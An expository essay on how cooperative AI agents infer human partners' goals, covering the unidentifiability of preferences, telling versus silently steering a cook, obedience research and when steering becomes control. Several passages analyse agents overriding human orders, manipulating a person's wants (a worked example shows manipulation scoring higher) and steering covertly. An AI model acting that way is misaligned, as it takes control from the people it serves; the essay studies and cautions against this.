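An agent can learn which convention is more common without much data. If it watched 11 unrelated people in the corridor, there would be about an 8% chance that most of them kept right, the less common convention. With 25 people, the chance would be about 2%. The agent would have to watch people interact with one another, because its own partners may have adapted to it, and it could mistake a habit it had taught them for a common one.

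The agent also needs to know whom this person will meet. Perhaps 70% of people in the city keep left, but 80% of the person's colleagues keep right. Steering the person to the left would cut their chance of matching a colleague from 80% to 20%. The person probably knows better than the agent whom they will work with, so the agent should ask before steering.

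## When apparent poor play is a different goal, and when help becomes control

People also tend to know better than an agent what they want. A player in the cooking game who keeps choosing onions although tomato soups score double may not know about the bonus, or she may know and want to make onion soup anyway. Either way, she counts as a suboptimal partner, because the definition uses the task's stated goal, which may not be hers. Steering her towards tomatoes helps her only if she would have wanted the bonus. If she wants to make onion soup, it makes her worse at what she is trying to do.

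### Why watching her is not enough

A person's behaviour depends on her goals and on how she turns them into actions, including her beliefs, habits and mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the second part her planner. An observer sees only the actions, and several combinations of goals and planner fit the onion player's actions equally well.

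| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Many points | Sensibly, but she thinks all soups pay the same, and the onions are closer |
| Onion soup | Sensibly, and she knows about the bonus |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed routine of fetching onions |
| Few points | Exactly like the person in the first row, against her own wishes |

All four predict onions every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same problem arises with any behaviour. Whatever a person does, and whatever goal an observer attributes to her, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. Even a machine that could predict her every move in every kitchen could not work out her goal from those predictions alone. Whatever it did on her behalf, some goal that fits her behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

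When several explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest. The paper's main result is that this preference doesn't help here, if the simplest explanation is the one that the shortest computer program can produce. The fixed routine is close to the shortest, because its program only has to list what she does. Wanting few points and acting against her own wishes takes about as short a program as wanting many points, because it only reverses the goal and the planner. The explanation a sensible observer would give probably takes a longer program, since it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it.

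People nevertheless guess each other's goals all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't learn these assumptions from observation alone. Designers would need to give a machine some assumptions of this kind.

Their poker example suggests what kind of assumption might work. Alice holds a full house, which only four tens can beat, and she stays in against Bob. She might want the money and think four tens are unlikely, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confident play as a sign that he has the tens. You could tell which she wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. This still assumes that people act sensibly on what they know, but that is much weaker than assuming they never make mistakes.

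### Telling her, then watching

The agent can give the cook the missing fact by telling her that tomato soups pay double. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that she shares the goal of scoring points. Before the message, she would pick onions 90% of the time whichever goal she had, so even ten onions in a row leave the estimate at 80%. After the message, suppose she picks onions 10% of the time if she shares the goal and still 90% of the time if she doesn't. If she then picks an onion, the chance that she shares the goal is

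(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

A second onion lowers it to 0.05.

Suppose also that steering gains 1 if she shares the goal and loses 3 if she doesn't. Steering is then worthwhile on average only if the chance that she shares the goal is above 0.75. At 0.8, the agent should steer, with an expected gain of 0.2. After one onion, steering has an expected loss of about 1.8, so the agent should no longer steer.

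The message may also make steering unnecessary. If she shares the goal, she will pick tomatoes herself 90% of the time, so the message alone gains 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on average, more than three times as much as steering. This estimate leaves out the time the message takes and any loss when someone who wants onion soup chooses a tomato herself.

These figures depend on the assumed 10%. She might have missed the message, or she might agree that tomatoes are better and still reach for onions out of habit.

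| Situation | Chance she shares the goal, after one onion | After two onions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has told her nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| She has understood the message | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| There is a 30% chance that she missed the message | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Habit makes her pick onions half the time even if she shares the goal | 0.69 | 0.55 |

If she may have missed the message, watching her pick more onions hardly changes the estimate, because someone who missed it would keep picking them. The agent should repeat the message instead of continuing to watch. The estimate is below 0.75 in every case where the agent has told her, so the agent shouldn't steer. She might still welcome the help if she has a bad habit, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

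The teammate's choice of a tomato after the agent's message is weaker evidence that she wants tomato soup than it seems. Everyone obeyed HERB, the table-carrying robot, when it gave a command, so some people who would rather make onion soup may switch just because the agent mentioned tomatoes. If such people switch 40% of the time, there is still a 10% chance that a teammate who chooses a tomato wanted onion soup.

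### Acting to find out what someone wants

A robot can sometimes learn a person's goal without speaking. Ghose and colleagues, whose planning method appeared in the first section, use the term critical decision points for the situations their robot looks for, where a person's next move reveals the goal. They measure how revealing a situation is by

disagreement = sum over pairs of goals of D(next actions under one goal, next actions under the other)

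where D is a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a cook is equally likely to be making a salad or a stew. While either cook would still be fetching the same vegetables, D is 0 and the robot learns nothing. Once all the ingredients are out, the salad cook puts the kale in the bowl 90% of the time, and the stew cook puts it in the pan 90% of the time. If D is the gap between their chances of using the bowl, it is now 0.8. Seeing the kale go into the pan raises the chance of stew from 50% to 90%.

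The robot can create this situation by fetching the remaining ingredients itself. It favours actions that are useful for many meals, such as fetching a spoon or water, because they do little harm if its guess is wrong. Doing these general jobs also leaves the person with more specific ones. In the cooking task, the robot looks four moves ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each move, giving up to 625 sequences. It scores each sequence on how useful it is across meals and how much it would reveal, takes the first step of the best one, and plans again after the person has moved.

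The researchers tested this with simulated cooks who took turns with the robot to make 30 different meals. Without unnecessary steps, a meal took 18.7 steps on average. They then tried two meals with a real robot arm. The table shows how many extra steps each method needed.

| Method | Simulation, average | Kale smoothie, real robot | Nut parfait, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-revealing robot | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
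| Picks the action expected to change its estimate most | 7.0 | 7 | 8 |
| Looks for revealing situations but ignores earlier steps | 9.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Helps with whichever meal seems most likely so far | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In the simulations, the goal-revealing robot usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong one around the middle. The robot that tried only to change its own estimate quickly made mistakes such as fetching an onion for the smoothie. But the simulated cooks followed recipes the designers had written, and in the real trials one of the researchers played the person. The results show that the planner works when people behave as it assumes, but not how people who don't know the method would respond.

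Ghose and colleagues also had a robot seek a hider. The seeker showed itself to make the hider flee towards a revealing spot, then moved out of view so that the hider would return to their planned route. In tests with real robots, where a researcher again controlled the hider, the seeker caught them in 27 steps on average. A robot that chased the hider whenever it could see them needed 24 more steps, and one that explored at random needed 39 more. The hider was worse off because of what the seeker learned, so a robot that works out what someone wants may use that information against them.

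This method solves only half of the onion problem, because Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally and make no mistakes. If a player picked onions when both crates were equally close, a robot using the method would conclude that she wanted onion soup, even if she had never heard of the bonus. The robot would have to tell her about the bonus first and then let her choose between equally close crates, because if the onions were much closer, she might pick them whatever her goal was.

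### Training with partners who want something else

An agent can also go along with a person's play without working out the reasons for it. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, start with a kitchen where the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup scores better, but a person may dislike onions and fetch tomatoes anyway. An agent trained with the usual varied partners had played only with partners who cooked onions, so it kept adding onions to the person's pot, and the mixed soup was worthless.

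To avoid this, Yu and colleagues give some of the simulated partners a hidden reward, which assigns a randomly chosen number of points to each type of event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The partner learns to maximise this hidden reward while its teammate learns to maximise the team's score, and the researchers discard partners that behave too much alike. The final agent, HSP, trains with 36 partners, half with hidden rewards and half playing for the ordinary score. HSP is also one of the four agents that Biswas and colleagues compare.

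HSP averaged 278 points with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, compared with 16 to 23 for agents trained without hidden rewards. Yu and colleagues also tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, HSP put the wrong ingredient into a partly filled pot about half as often as the other agents did, and it was the only agent that added a tomato to a pot of tomatoes. When people cooked onions, HSP scored 340, within the other agents' range of 325 to 344, so it lost little by being ready for people who preferred tomatoes. People also preferred HSP to the other agents when they could play however they liked. The researchers treat these preferences as their main measure because the game's score may not reflect what a person is trying to do.

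Hidden rewards don't separate goals from mistakes, though. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some hidden reward, which is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A player who has never heard of a tomato bonus looks like one who loves onions, and HSP would help both make onion soup. With the values used above, helping a player make onion soup gives up a gain of 1 if she shares the goal and avoids a loss of 3 if she doesn't. This is the safer choice when the agent can neither tell her about the bonus nor find out what she wants.

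### Obeying someone who makes mistakes

A player may order an agent to move out of her way. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that shares a person's goal but has to work out that goal from her orders. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that acts on its best estimate of what she wants. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot sometimes disobeys her, and it earns more reward than one that always obeys.

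Suppose a person asks a robot for onions on eight days out of ten and tomatoes on the other two. If she always wants onions and the tomato orders were slips, a robot that obeys her brings the right thing on eight days, and one that overrules her and always brings onions is right on all ten. But if she asked for tomatoes because a guest was coming, and the robot's model doesn't account for guests, the obedient robot is right on all ten days and the one that overrules her is right on eight.

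Milli and colleagues find the same thing in general. If a robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and may do worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant extras in the model make it obey more than it should, but it still does better than the robot that always obeys. A model of the cooking game that counts only points cannot represent a liking for onion soup, so every order for onions looks like a mistake. The researchers suggest using the person's first order to check whether a model is missing something. A robot that acts on the goal that best fits the person's orders should nearly always obey the first one, so if it calculates that it should disobey, its model is probably incomplete.

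The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling her, but that gain takes longer to appear because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants. In the long term, Milli and colleagues want robots that decide for themselves when to obey, but they recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by this argument, a robot that served people's preferences best would take control away from anyone irrational. It might even gain by changing what a person wants. Suppose leaving her alone gives a reward of 10 under her present goal. Manipulating her into wanting something easy to supply gives 1,000 if the new want counts as her real goal and 5 if it doesn't. If the robot assigns a 1% chance to the new want counting, manipulating her has an expected reward of about 15, so it manipulates her.

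Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine overrides a person's goal when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that goal badly. By this definition, a machine also overrides her goal if it could make her perfectly rational and doesn't. They acknowledge that the definition leaves out self-determination. A person may reasonably prefer to make her own mistakes, and a score of how well she reaches her goal can't reflect that preference.

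### Whose goal, what refusal costs, and whether she would agree

Hong and colleagues warn that their cooking agents could do harm by steering people towards the wrong objective. They point to recommender systems, where such influence wastes people's time and can polarise them, and call for agents that properly track their uncertainty. The 0.75 threshold is useful only to an agent that does this, because an overconfident agent's estimate will pass the threshold when it shouldn't.

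Uncertainty about a teammate's goal matters in deciding whether to steer her at all. Whether steering is help or control depends on whose goal the change serves, whether she can easily refuse, and whether she would accept the influence if she knew about it. The answers are quite different for HERB, the cooking agent and the merging cars.

HERB and its partner shared the goal of getting the table out of the room, and turning it so that HERB faced the door served that goal, assuming the researchers were right about which way was better. If a person refused, HERB blocked them for a few turns and then gave way. People would probably accept the influence if they knew about it, since nearly everyone switched when HERB explained its reason. The fixed version of HERB never gave way, so it controlled people even though it was steering them towards a shared goal.

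Onion blocking is harder to judge. The change serves the designers' bonus, which the player may not want. HERB stopped steering when a person kept refusing, whereas the agent in the game that Hong and colleagues describe stopped blocking when the player appeared to be heading for the tomatoes. She can walk around the agent or wait, but if it blocks her each time she heads for the onions, the players who most want onion soup are hindered the most. Telling her about the bonus would make the blocking unnecessary if she shares the goal, and if she doesn't, she would probably object to being blocked.

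The merging cars' behavior mostly benefited the cars, since slowing the driver gave the car points that the driver lost. The car's influence depended on the risk of a collision if the driver refused to yield. That influence would also be hard to keep if drivers knew exactly how the car worked and when it would stop. Drivers might accept a car that slowed them before roadworks for the same reason they accept speed limits. But they know about a speed limit in advance, and its effect doesn't depend on drivers being uncertain.

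### When an agent can reasonably stay silent

A machine's silence doesn't necessarily mean it is concealing something. Ghose and colleagues point out that some disabilities make it hard for a person to say what they want. Requests also leave out details, such as whether to make oatmeal with milk or water and which toppings to add, and a robot that asked about every one would be a burden.

Silence can also put less pressure on people. Some people kept to their own way with the silent HERB, but nobody did with the HERB that gave commands. If any of them had good reasons, they were freer to act on them with the silent robot. An agent that announced every plate it moved would also be tiresome, and few people would want to be consulted about something they can ignore.

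The choice between speaking and steering silently also depends on how much speaking sets the team back. In the onion example, a message gains 0.72 on average and silent steering gains 0.2, so steering is better if speaking sets the team back by more than 0.52, about half of what successful steering gains. It could easily do so in an emergency or a fast game. When the agent and the player cook together for an hour, one sentence at the start sets them back hardly at all.

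None of these reasons applies to an agent that stays silent because the person would refuse if she knew about the steering. Researchers can check for this by describing the steering to people who have not yet played and asking whether they would accept it. Asking players afterwards is a weaker test, because the steering may have changed what they want. If one person in ten would object, a survey of 30 people has only about a 4% chance of including no objectors, so a fairly small survey is probably enough.
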